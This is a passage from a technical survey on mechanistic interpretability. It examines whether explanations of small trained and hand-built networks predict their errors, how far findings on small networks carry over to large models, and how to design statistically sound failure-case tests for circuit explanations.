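ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Training has to make some unlikely things happen, such as two constants almost matching, and a full explanation should contain no more coincidence than training can account for. This rules out explaining a larger network by checking its wedges one by one. The number of wedges grows exponentially with the length of the input, so the checks would soon need more bits than the parameters contain.

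Nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation the training supplied. ARC says only that 40 bits is a plausible match, so the claim of "full understanding" is partly a judgement. Squared error is easier to measure, and ARC now relies on it more.

Neither score checks individual errors. An explanation could predict the right error rate but get the inputs wrong, just as a circuit can make errors as often as the full model but on different prompts. The explanation of the ten-parameter network avoids this problem because it also predicts which inputs the network gets wrong.

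### Larger networks and their hand-built versions

The next network ARC studied closely has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. It already has too many wedges for checking them one by one to be a satisfying explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar wedges together. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

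The network that ARC's researchers could not fully explain has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found that five of the neurons form a fairly simple group. One approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others compute something close to a "leave-one-out maximum", the largest number so far if one position is ignored. These maxima are useful because ignoring the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while ignoring any other number leaves it unchanged.

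Most of the remaining 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not describe them in the same way. Its approximations were also less accurate for the more complicated neurons. But the researchers extended the idea themselves by building a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

It is tempting to take the hand-built network as an explanation of the trained one, but it makes too few errors for that. Even if the trained network shared every one of those errors, most of the trained network's own errors would be left over. Dividing one error rate by the other gives the highest error agreement that each of ARC's hand-built networks could have:

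| Parameters in the trained network | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the hand-built network | Highest possible error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% | 100% | 0% |
| 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | 0.7% |
| 432 | 95.3% | 99% | 21% |

On inputs that the 432-parameter network gets right, the hand-built network must give the same answer about 99% of the time, but ARC doesn't present the hand-built network as an explanation. ARC calls its account incomplete because it hasn't turned that account into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

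They have challenged others to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy that matches sampling, and say that success would be a major breakthrough. Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network takes so little compute. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error in the estimated accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points.

Readers have made some progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One studied four of the neurons and found that the signals feeding into them are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This weighted sum accounts for 99.2% of the variation overall, and about 95% in some subsets.

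Another reader, Keane, found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%. The errors therefore depend on the eight smaller numbers, which don't affect the right answer. These numbers are a cause in the input, like the parameter names that misled Gemma. Keane's result doesn't show how they interfere inside the network.

Keane then described the network as a series of linear steps, with a different combination for each possible pair of positions of the two largest numbers. However, the formula contains only those two numbers. It describes the network on simplified inputs, where the network makes no errors, so it can't yet explain the 4.7% of ordinary inputs on which the network fails. Neither reader's comments include an accuracy estimate derived from the parameters.

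ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of wide networks with random parameters. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate the probability of some events too rare for sampling to detect, which would help predict rare failures.

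The method stops working as networks get deeper, and training adds structure that it doesn't handle. Hilton, Christiano and Wu launched a contest in June to improve estimates for random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), they acknowledge that trained networks remain difficult "even for tiny models".

ARC had conjectured that mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling by a certain margin. In December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The original, weaker conjecture, that a mechanistic estimate can at least match sampling, is still open.

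### Recovering a secret rule

Anyone studying AlgZoo's networks knows what task they were trained on. In 2023, Stephen Casper released two small networks and kept their tasks secret, because he thought interpretability researchers too often chose models that suited their methods. Solvers had to recover the program that labelled the training data and explain how the network worked. Casper describes Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn's results in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

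One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. The secret rule put a picture in class 1 if it was very similar to or very different from one particular image of a "1", and in class 0 otherwise. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found two groups of neurons, one that detects that image and one that detects its negative. If either group is active enough, the network outputs class 1.

They stated the rule differently from Casper. He had added up the differences between pixels, while they multiplied the images pixel by pixel. The two versions are almost equivalent. If a pixel in the reference image has a value *c* of 0 or 1, and the same pixel in the other picture has a value *x* between 0 and 1, then

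|*x* − *c*| = *c* − 2*x*(*c* − ½).

Adding this up over all the pixels gives a constant minus twice the solvers' score. Handwritten digits have some grey pixels, so the match isn't exact.

Casper calls this solution a clear win, and it explains well how the network separates the classes, but it explains much less about the network's mistakes. The recovered rule matched the network's answers on about 96% of pictures, and the network was right on about 96% of test pictures. We would expect these figures to be similar if the solvers had found the intended rule, since that rule disagrees with the network exactly where the network is wrong. The rule's 96% agreement with the network therefore doesn't explain the errors.

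### The transformer that had not learned the rule

Casper's other network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models. It took two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, and output 0 or 1. It was right on 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs, so it made about 180 errors in total.

The secret program added up points for several conditions and returned 1 if the total was at least zero. Two conditions compared the square of one number with a multiple of the square root of the other. Another term depended only on *x* and repeated at irregular intervals. The last condition, which applied only in some cases, was whether *x* + *y* was less than 133. On a grid of all pairs, these terms produce two curved boundaries, a pattern of horizontal bars and one straight diagonal boundary.

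Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described a mechanism but did not recover the program. In their account, *x* and *y* each contribute to two scores, and the network answers 1 if both scores pass a threshold. The contributions form a compressed table of the training data. They argued that the program could not be recovered from the network because the network had not learned it. Casper accepted their work as a solution "with an asterisk" and agreed that the network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby pairs.

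This was the right decision if the aim is to understand the network, because knowing the program would not help anyone predict the errors of a network that doesn't use it.

But the evidence for the proposed explanation also came mostly from right answers. The solvers tested it with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is accurate, the output should barely change. With all the replacements made, the transformer labeled 94.1% of pairs correctly, down from 98.6%, so the explanation captures most of what produces the right answers. But the transformer made about four times as many errors with the replacements as without them, so this result can't show whether the explanation captures the original errors.

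Casper still wanted to know why the errors occurred near the curved boundaries when the network had learned the irregular bars so well. A later analysis, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* (2023), comes closer to an answer. For each value of *x*, it considers how many times the correct label changes as *y* increases, which is at most twice. The network made no errors where the label never changes, some where it changes once, and more where it changes twice.

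The proposed reason is that the network represents *x* exactly but *y* only roughly when it computes the answer. A probe could recover *x* from the activations after the attention layer 100% of the time, but *y* only 78% of the time. One of the eight attention heads seems to carry most of the information about *y*. Ablating all eight heads left the network's answer unchanged on 92.9% of pairs, while ablating all but that one left it unchanged on 97.1%.

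This would explain why the network did well on the bars, which depend only on *x*. At a curved boundary, the network has to compare *y* with a precise cutoff, so a rough value isn't enough.

However, the pattern of errors doesn't favour this account over the earlier one. A network that interpolates from nearby pairs would also make mistakes near boundaries, and none where there is no boundary. A rough value of *y* should also cause errors near the straight diagonal boundary, which depends on *y* too, but Casper saw errors only near the curves, and why they occur only there remains unexplained.

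The later analysis also found that four of the 1,024 neurons in the next layer could reproduce 98.7% of the network's answers. The secret program matches 98.6% of them without reproducing any of the network's errors. The four neurons did worst for the values of *x* where the label changes twice, which is also where the full network makes the most errors.

The analyst then built a transformer by hand that follows the secret program perfectly. Like ARC's hand-built networks, it shows that a mechanism of this kind can do the task, but not that the trained network uses it. The analyst acknowledges this and warns that if the new account is right and the old one is wrong, causal scrubbing gave a good score to a wrong explanation.

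### Predicting errors from a mechanism

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer trained to add whole numbers. They found that it handles the digits largely in parallel and uses nearby columns to decide when to carry a 1. This works for most sums, but occasionally a carry has to pass through many columns. In 44,445 + 55,555, the carry from the last column passes through the other four, each of which adds up to 9 without it. Their account implies that the network should do poorly on such sums, and these were the rare sums it got wrong.

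A short calculation shows why an ordinary test could miss the problem. Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time, and to exactly 9 10% of the time. The chance that a carry starts in the last column of a five-digit sum and passes through all the others is therefore

0.45 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 1 in 22,000.

A test on 1,000 random sums would probably contain no such case, but someone who knew the mechanism could write down dozens. The account of arithmetic in Llama3-8B does not provide a way to construct such cases.

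The explanations of the addition transformer and the ten-parameter network can predict errors because they include the imperfections that cause them. In the addition transformer, information about carries doesn't travel far enough, and in the ten-parameter network, two constants are slightly unequal. ARC's hand-built networks and the recovered rule for the digit pictures leave out the imperfections, so they are better at explaining how a network could do the task than where the trained one fails.

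A network that is perfectly accurate on its task has no errors there to test an explanation against. For example, in April 2026, Bau Lab published a puzzle in which solvers have to reverse-engineer two small transformers trained to 100% accuracy.

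## How far do results on small networks carry over to large ones?

Researchers study the errors of very small networks, such as a ten-parameter network that confuses two nearly equal numbers, largely to learn which interpretability methods they can trust on large models. Several of them think a method's failure on a small network counts heavily against it, while success is weaker evidence in its favor because the method may still fail on a large network.

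### Why a failure might count for more than a success

The test networks in *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) are very small, and each performs a single task by a mechanism the researchers know. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a method that can't find the right circuit in these networks won't give faithful results on leading language models. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about the tiny networks in AlgZoo. Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should first be able to understand the tiny ones.

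Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) argue in *Tracr* that networks built by researchers will always be simpler than real ones and more likely to fit researchers' existing ideas. A method might succeed only because it exploits that simplicity, so the paper recommends treating tests on these networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose a method is as likely as not to work on large models. Suppose also that 90% of the methods that work on large models would pass a test on a small network, and that 60% of those that don't would pass it too. Then

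P(works on large models, given a pass) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%,

P(works on large models, given a failure) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%.

A pass raises the probability by 10 percentage points, while a failure lowers it by 30.

The main objection is that the 90% may be far too high, because some methods may need structure that only large models have. If only 60% of the good methods would pass the small test, the probability stays at 50% whether a method passes or fails, and the test is worthless. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Sparse autoencoders are a plausible example, because they are designed to find a large number of features that share a smaller number of dimensions, and a network that does one simple task has few features to find. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their tests for this reason.

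This objection is reasonable, but it shouldn't excuse every failure. Someone who says that a method needs richer structure should be able to say which structure. Researchers can then try to build a small network that has it, and if the method fails on that network too, the failure would be hard to dismiss.

Passing a test on a small network is stronger evidence for a method when the test is hard. If only 10% of the bad methods would pass, for example, a pass raises the probability that the method is good to 90%. Reproducing a small network's exact errors is harder than reproducing its right answers, so a method that did this would deserve more credit.

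### What small networks leave out

Researchers tend to choose tasks that have neat solutions and that the network performs well. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally be good at a task for an analysis of its mechanism to be meaningful. Choosing such tasks makes sense for explaining successes, but it leaves few errors to study. The two tasks that Zhang and colleagues dropped, addition and a simple multiple-choice task, had produced only seven and five errors on the test questions. They also left out a well-known task about spans of years, on which earlier work had reported perfect accuracy.

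Most of these tests also need answers that are a single token. Zhang and colleagues could test subtraction only on Llama, because Gemma and Qwen write numbers one digit at a time. This requirement excludes any error that develops over a sentence or a proof, and agents' failures are even harder to test.

Small networks may also have learned too little to make the errors that matter. A network that only sorts numbers has no associations with parameter names or famous people, so it can't make the mistakes Gemma made about "max" and "min" or Claude made about Andrej Karpathy.

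Finally, the mechanism a large model uses may not exist in a small one. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small answered 3% of the science questions and none of the addition problems correctly, so researchers could not use it to study how larger models do these tasks. GPT-2 small does well on the indirect object task, but they warn that even there it may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

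Larger models don't necessarily make fewer errors on a simple task. With the same prompts, Qwen (0.5 billion parameters) was right 99% of the time, Gemma (2 billion) 83% and Llama (8 billion) 71%. These models could write any word, so some of the answers counted as errors may be sensible continuations that don't begin with a name.

### Compiling a program into a network

One way to know a network's mechanism is to put it there. Lindner and colleagues' tool, Tracr, translates a program into the parameters of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. One program sorts a list of different numbers:

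1. For each number, count how many numbers in the list are smaller.
2. Use that count as the number's position in the sorted list.
3. Copy the number to that position.

Tracr turns the counting into one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, and the copying into a second attention layer. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the activations, so researchers can look up its value at any step.

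This tidiness also makes the networks unnatural. Most of their parameters are zero, and their features never overlap. RASP can't express components that make an answer slightly more or less likely, which are common in real language models.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to use fewer dimensions. The compressed sorting network was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. It seemed to store each number's target position differently. Because the network no longer followed the program exactly, the program was not a reliable ground truth.

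### Training a network to follow a known circuit

InterpBench tries to combine a known mechanism with more natural parameters. Gupta and colleagues start from a known circuit, usually one compiled by Tracr, and train an ordinary transformer to follow it:

1. They assign each part of the circuit to a part of the new network.
2. They replace the activations of matching parts in both with activations from another input, and train the new network to give the same output as the circuit.
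3. They do the same to parts of the new network that have no match, and train the output not to change.

Without the last step, the unmatched parts still influenced the answer. With it, the networks behaved as intended under this kind of replacement, and their parameters were distributed much like those of naturally trained networks. However, setting the unmatched parts to zero changed some outputs. Gupta and colleagues say the supposed circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider this form of ablation unreliable.

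The researchers compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the collection's 86 networks. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing, which learns what to switch off, was a close third when applied to connections and did worse when applied to whole components. EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, performed poorly.

EAP's poor score could be misleading, because it may come partly from the way Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. EAP relies on gradients, and these networks had unusually small ones, possibly because they were trained to match their circuits perfectly.

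The ranking also doesn't predict how well the methods capture errors. ACDC and EAP-IG performed about equally well on InterpBench, but EAP-IG's circuit for GPT-2 small reproduced over three times as many of the model's errors as ACDC's. EAP-IG's circuit also had 16 times as many connections, which may explain much of the difference.

InterpBench scores a method on where it locates a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on it to score AI agents' explanations of what the parts do. The known programs provide the right answers, but the ground truth for circuits in naturally trained models remains in doubt.

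### A language model with known parts

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute to its output at any position, so that output is an exact sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron.

The neurons also seem to have clear meanings. An AI model described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to predict whether the neuron would be active on other passages. It was right 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For neurons in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well, it was right 61% of the time.

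Korznikov and colleagues used this model to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which imitate what a layer does to its input. Their score is

similarity = average, over the true neuron vectors, of the cosine similarity to the closest learned vector.

Transcoders scored 0.709 and sparse autoencoders 0.465, which correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees between the true and learned vectors. Random directions would score roughly 0.24, because each true vector can match any of 8,192 candidates. Transcoders also scored higher in four other configurations, with scores of 0.559 to 0.720 compared with 0.365 to 0.469 for sparse autoencoders.

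This failure should count against the sparse autoencoder. The method is built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few vectors from a long list. Here that assumption was exactly true, and the researchers gave the autoencoder the right length for the list and the right number of active vectors, so it is hard to argue that it needed a richer model. The meaningful units could still be combinations of neurons, in which case the autoencoder would score lower for finding them, but the neurons' clear meanings make that less likely.

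The transcoders' success is weaker evidence about large networks. They still missed the true vectors by a wide margin in a model much simpler than Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose attribution graphs depend on transcoders. The Sparse Transformer is also too small to have features for world knowledge, abstract reasoning or long-range connections in a text.

### Do these networks make errors with a known cause?

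Results on small networks mostly don't carry over to large ones. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they matched the known circuits on all the validation data. One further network follows a simplified version of the published circuit for the indirect object task. The algorithm behind that circuit always gives the right name, so a network that follows it doesn't make the errors that the published circuit fails to explain.

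The Sparse Transformer makes errors, but nobody knows what causes them. Korznikov and colleagues know which neurons are active when the model picks a wrong word, but not why those neurons became active or which of them mattered. They extracted circuits for only 16 predictions, and the model gave each word a probability above 80%.

Even these confident predictions had redundant causes. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to restore 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing those three left 91% of it intact.

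Tracr comes closest, though Lindner and colleagues don't use it this way. Their sorting program works only if all the numbers are different. If a list contains the same number twice, both copies get the same target position and another position gets nothing. The cause of this error is known exactly, and Lindner and colleagues also give a version of the program that fixes it by breaking ties.

Researchers could compile many programs with deliberate bugs into networks and check whether a method finds the bugs. InterpBench's training procedure could then produce more natural networks with the same bugs. The resulting errors would have a known cause inside the network, unlike errors from faults planted in training data. But each bug is a rule that the network follows every time, while the errors traced in GPT-2 small arise when one influence happens to outweigh another. A method that finds broken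 rules may therefore miss errors like those in GPT-2 small.

| Test bed | How researchers know the truth | What is unnatural | Errors with a known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | They compile a program into the parameters | Mostly zero parameters and no overlapping features | Possible, if the program has a bug |
| InterpBench | They train the network to follow a known circuit | One task per network, and unusually small gradients | Almost none |
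| Sparse Transformer | Each feed-forward output is a sum of eight known vectors | Only eight neurons per layer are active at a time, and the text is all children's stories | None, because the causes of its errors are unknown |

### Several explanations can pass the same test

These test beds assume that a network has one correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

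Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer on every validation input when run on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be labelled as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 536 ways that fitted the activations. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

Starting from a proposed algorithm didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched the network for parts that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matches that passed every test in which they swapped activations between inputs, including some for each algorithm.

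Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Large language models are both wider and trained on far more tasks, so these results don't show which effect would dominate in them.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may differ from their networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. This seems right, since there is little reason to trust tests on other networks if they can't single out an explanation in one with six hidden neurons. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits can change substantially when researchers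 replace the examples used to find them with equivalent ones.

An explanation arguably need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. But explanations that give the same predictions on ordinary inputs may give different ones on unusual inputs. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network solves its task perfectly, so there are no errors to help researchers choose between the 85 circuits that are candidate explanations. Researchers could add noise to the inputs until the network starts to fail, then see which circuits fail in the same way. This should eliminate some circuits but would probably leave more than one.

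### When does a finding apply to another model?

A researcher may want to carry over a particular finding, such as "these heads copy names", rather than trust in a method. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for this, and proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

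- They do the same job.
- They appear at a similar point in training.
- They occupy similar positions in the network.
- They interact with other components in similar ways.
- They correspond to similar geometric patterns in the parameters or activations.

Trott regards doing the same job as the minimum requirement and the others as additional evidence. He tried the scheme on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each with different random starting points.

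The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their locations varied. In larger models, they appeared slightly earlier and attended more strongly to the previous token. A claim about when these heads form would therefore carry over much better than a claim about which layer contains them.

This is encouraging, but the heads are very simple mechanisms. Trott measured only where they attended, which doesn't establish that they did the same job. He also didn't examine the models' errors.

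He considers the objection that automated methods could make such theories unnecessary, because researchers could analyse each new model from scratch. They would then not need to carry over findings, but they would still need to know whether the method works on the new model.

### What would justify the step to larger models?

The most direct test would be to apply the same method to the same kind of error in models of increasing size, and score the method the same way each time. Ideally, the models would share an architecture and training data, so that size was the only important difference.

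Zhang and colleagues' results come close to answering this question. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for the harder science questions in three models. The table combines their numbers for small circuits.

| Model | Parameters | Circuit's share of connections | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion | 2% | 59.3% | 38.5% | 20.8 points |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 1% | 80.3% | 54.4% | 25.9 points |
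| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 2% | 80.0% | 54.9% | 25.1 points |

In each model, the circuit reproduced fewer errors than right answers, and the gap was similar even though the largest model is 16 times the size of the smallest. This suggests the weakness isn't confined to one small model. But the models come from different companies and had different training data, and the same share of connections means many more connections in Llama than in Qwen. The similar gaps may also have different causes. Llama's gap disappeared when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close right answers, while much of Qwen's disagreement came from a bias towards some answer options.

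Two of the studies that traced errors to a mechanism covered several models. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' study of wrong sums, the largest model had less than three times as many parameters as the smallest. Rai, Moran and colleagues' study of bracket errors covered a wider range of sizes, but its main evidence was a repair, which doesn't show that they had found what normally causes the errors.

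The indirect object task would suit a better study, because GPT-2 small, Qwen, Gemma and Llama can all do it and all make some mistakes. Researchers could measure error agreement on the task across a family such as Pythia, leaving out models too small to do it. If a method's score held steady as the models grew, researchers could reasonably trust the method on a somewhat larger model. If the score fell with each increase in size, a good result on the smallest model would be no reason to trust the method on the next largest.

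## How should a failure-case test be designed?

Several of the studies so far would have been more convincing with one extra step. The medical-triage study had no random control at the steering strength that worked best, and researchers found the two mechanisms behind GPT-2 small's wrong names in the same 137 errors they used to measure them. Such steps are easy to plan and hard to add later. These are the main decisions, in order, with the mistake that each one prevents:

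1. Say which kind of cause the explanation names: part of the input, something in the training data, or a component of the model. Otherwise researchers may treat a successful prompt edit as evidence about a component.
2. Choose the failure cases before running the tool. Otherwise it is tempting to keep only the errors that the tool explains well.
3. Decide what will count as the truth: a planted fault, exact reproduction of the error, edits to the input, or a repair. Without one of these, people will judge the explanation by how plausible it sounds.
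4. Write down what the explanation predicts and which result would count against it. A vague explanation can fit almost any result afterwards.
5. Choose baselines and controls, such as the same investigator without the tool, random components, and right answers that were equally close calls. Otherwise the tool may get credit for clues in the transcript, or for an effect that any disturbance of the model would have.
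6. Keep some errors for a final test. An explanation can fit the errors that researchers used to develop it and still fail on others.
7. Report right answers and errors separately, with the number of each. A high average can hide a failure on every single error.

Researchers often can't write a precise prediction until they have looked at some errors. They can explore one set of errors freely, publish their predictions, and only then look at a second set. Committing to predictions in advance is called preregistration, and psychologists adopted it after their field's replication crisis, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts.

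For circuits, Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts once into those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong, then using the same division for every circuit, circuit size and type of ablation. They also suggest reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the prompts the model gets wrong. Suppose a circuit gives the model's wrong answer on 40 of 100 errors, a different wrong answer on 35 and the right answer on 25. Its error agreement is 40%, while it is wrong on 75% of the errors. It therefore reproduces much of the model's tendency to fail but misses many of its specific mistakes.

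### Matching the claim to the evidence

The causal ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual helps with the first decision. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing a layer's activations makes the model refuse, the change affects refusals under the conditions tested. That isn't enough to identify *the* refusal mechanism, and the change may not work on new prompts written to get around refusals.

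The same distinctions apply to errors:

| Type of evidence | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts which answers will be wrong | The activations contain information about the errors | Whether the model uses that information |
| Intervention | Ablating a component lowers the error rate on 200 prompts | The component affects errors on prompts like these | Whether other components matter too |
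| Counterfactual | Rerunning one failed prompt with one activation changed gives the right answer | This change would have prevented this error | Whether it would prevent any other error |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Those claims aren't necessarily wrong, because the study judged strength partly from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely. But readers can't tell when a researcher is using a verb loosely, so it is safer to write "ablating these heads corrected 60 of 100 errors" than "these heads cause the error".

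### How many errors are enough?

The two benchmark tasks that Zhang and colleagues left out, with seven and five errors, show why small samples are a problem. Suppose a circuit had reproduced three of the seven. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works for small samples, gives the range of underlying rates that fit such a result:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

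where *p* is the share of errors reproduced, *n* is the number of errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The last row of the table is the real result for the published GPT-2 small circuit, and the others are invented.

| Errors reproduced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% to 35% |
| 3 of 7 | 43% | 16% to 75% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 134 of 884 | 15% | 13% to 18% |

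A circuit that reproduces three out of seven tested errors might reproduce as few as one-sixth of the model's errors overall or as many as three-quarters. Even if it reproduces five out of five, the range of plausible rates is still wide.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an interval of zero width for zero out of seven, which wrongly implies certainty. It relies on the central limit theorem, which needs many independent observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. It also found that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the same data, does poorly on small samples. If none of the seven errors counted as a success, no redraw will contain a success, so the bootstrap interval will also have zero width.

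Researchers need at most about 0.96/*m*² errors to estimate error agreement to within ±*m*. A margin of 10 percentage points therefore requires at most about 96 errors, and a margin of 5 points at most about 384. GPT-2 small errs on 0.884% of prompts in the indirect object task, so collecting that many errors would take about 11,000 and 43,000 prompts, respectively.

Researchers can test circuits on a subset of the prompts used to test the full model. Zhang and colleagues ran the full model on 100,000 prompts, then tested the circuits on all 884 errors and a sample of 10,000 correct answers. They weighted the results to match the original proportions of errors and correct answers.

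Comparing two tools on a handful of errors is harder still. Suppose one tool explains three of seven errors, and another explains the same three plus three more. The tools differ on only three errors, and if they were equally good, there would be a one in four chance that the same tool did better on all three.

These calculations assume that the errors are independent. If 40 of 50 errors come from one sentence template, they may all have the same cause, and the test has far fewer than 50 separate cases. Running one failed prompt 30 times, as the CHIVE pipeline does, shows how often that prompt fails but provides only one failure case.

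### Choices that change the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices in any test of a circuit by ablation:

- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what value to insert
- at which positions in the text to insert it
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

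Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six design choices. They also tested the published circuit for GPT-2 small by ablating connections at specific positions, the method that most closely matched its designers' hypothesis. The median score was well over 100%, compared with the designers' 87%.

A tiny compiled network shows that the choice of ablation can change which circuit counts as correct. The network reads a string of letters and reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about each letter's position, which is the same for every string. The connection seems unnecessary if its signal is replaced with the signal from another string, because nothing changes. Replacing the signal with zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection seem essential.

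An earlier comparison defined the right circuit by setting activations to zero but searched for it by swapping in activations from other inputs, and all three search methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both steps, all three methods found the right circuit perfectly.

Researchers should therefore choose the ablation to suit the claim. Miller and colleagues suggest ablating with zeros if the circuit for the indirect object task should include the components that make GPT-2 small output a name at all, and with averages if the circuit only needs to choose between names. Repeating the test with a second reasonable ablation is also worthwhile, because the published circuit's error agreement ranged from 10% to 41% across three ablations.

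Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other about half the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score should carry no information about the full model's score.
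- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that researchers added at random.

Two compiled networks passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The GPT-2 small circuits for indirect objects and for spans of years passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit and about 50% in the years circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The indirect object circuit is still far from arbitrary, because it was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

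The equivalence test has two weaknesses as a failure-case test. A circuit passes when the test finds no clear difference between it and the model, which is more likely with little data, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their test misses real differences. They also allowed the circuit to outscore the model on 40% to 60% of inputs, so errors on fewer than 1% of prompts can hardly affect the result. Researchers interested in errors would have to run the test on the errors alone.

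Later work asks whether a search would find the same circuit again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on redrawn data and compared pairs of circuits:

overlap = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit).

The average overlap was 0.56 across three language models and three tasks. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redraws.

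Changing the search settings had an even larger effect in some cases. On the task about spans of years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits with 10 and 28 connections in a small Llama model. The outputs of these circuits differed from the model's on 20% and 19% of inputs, but the circuits' reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three connections.

Several methods from 2026 try to deal with this instability. *CIRCUS* runs the search under many settings and reports how often each connection stays in the circuit. *Certified Circuits* abstains on borderline components. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses a more stable search and runs it separately for each sentence template, because different templates activate different circuits. But a search that gives almost no weight to errors may miss the same mechanism every time, so even a stable circuit needs to be tested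 on failure cases.

### Who should judge the explanation?

An explanation that helps a developer may be useless to someone who only wants to know whether to trust a model's output. So the people who judge explanations in the test should resemble the intended users, and their task should have an answer that researchers can check.

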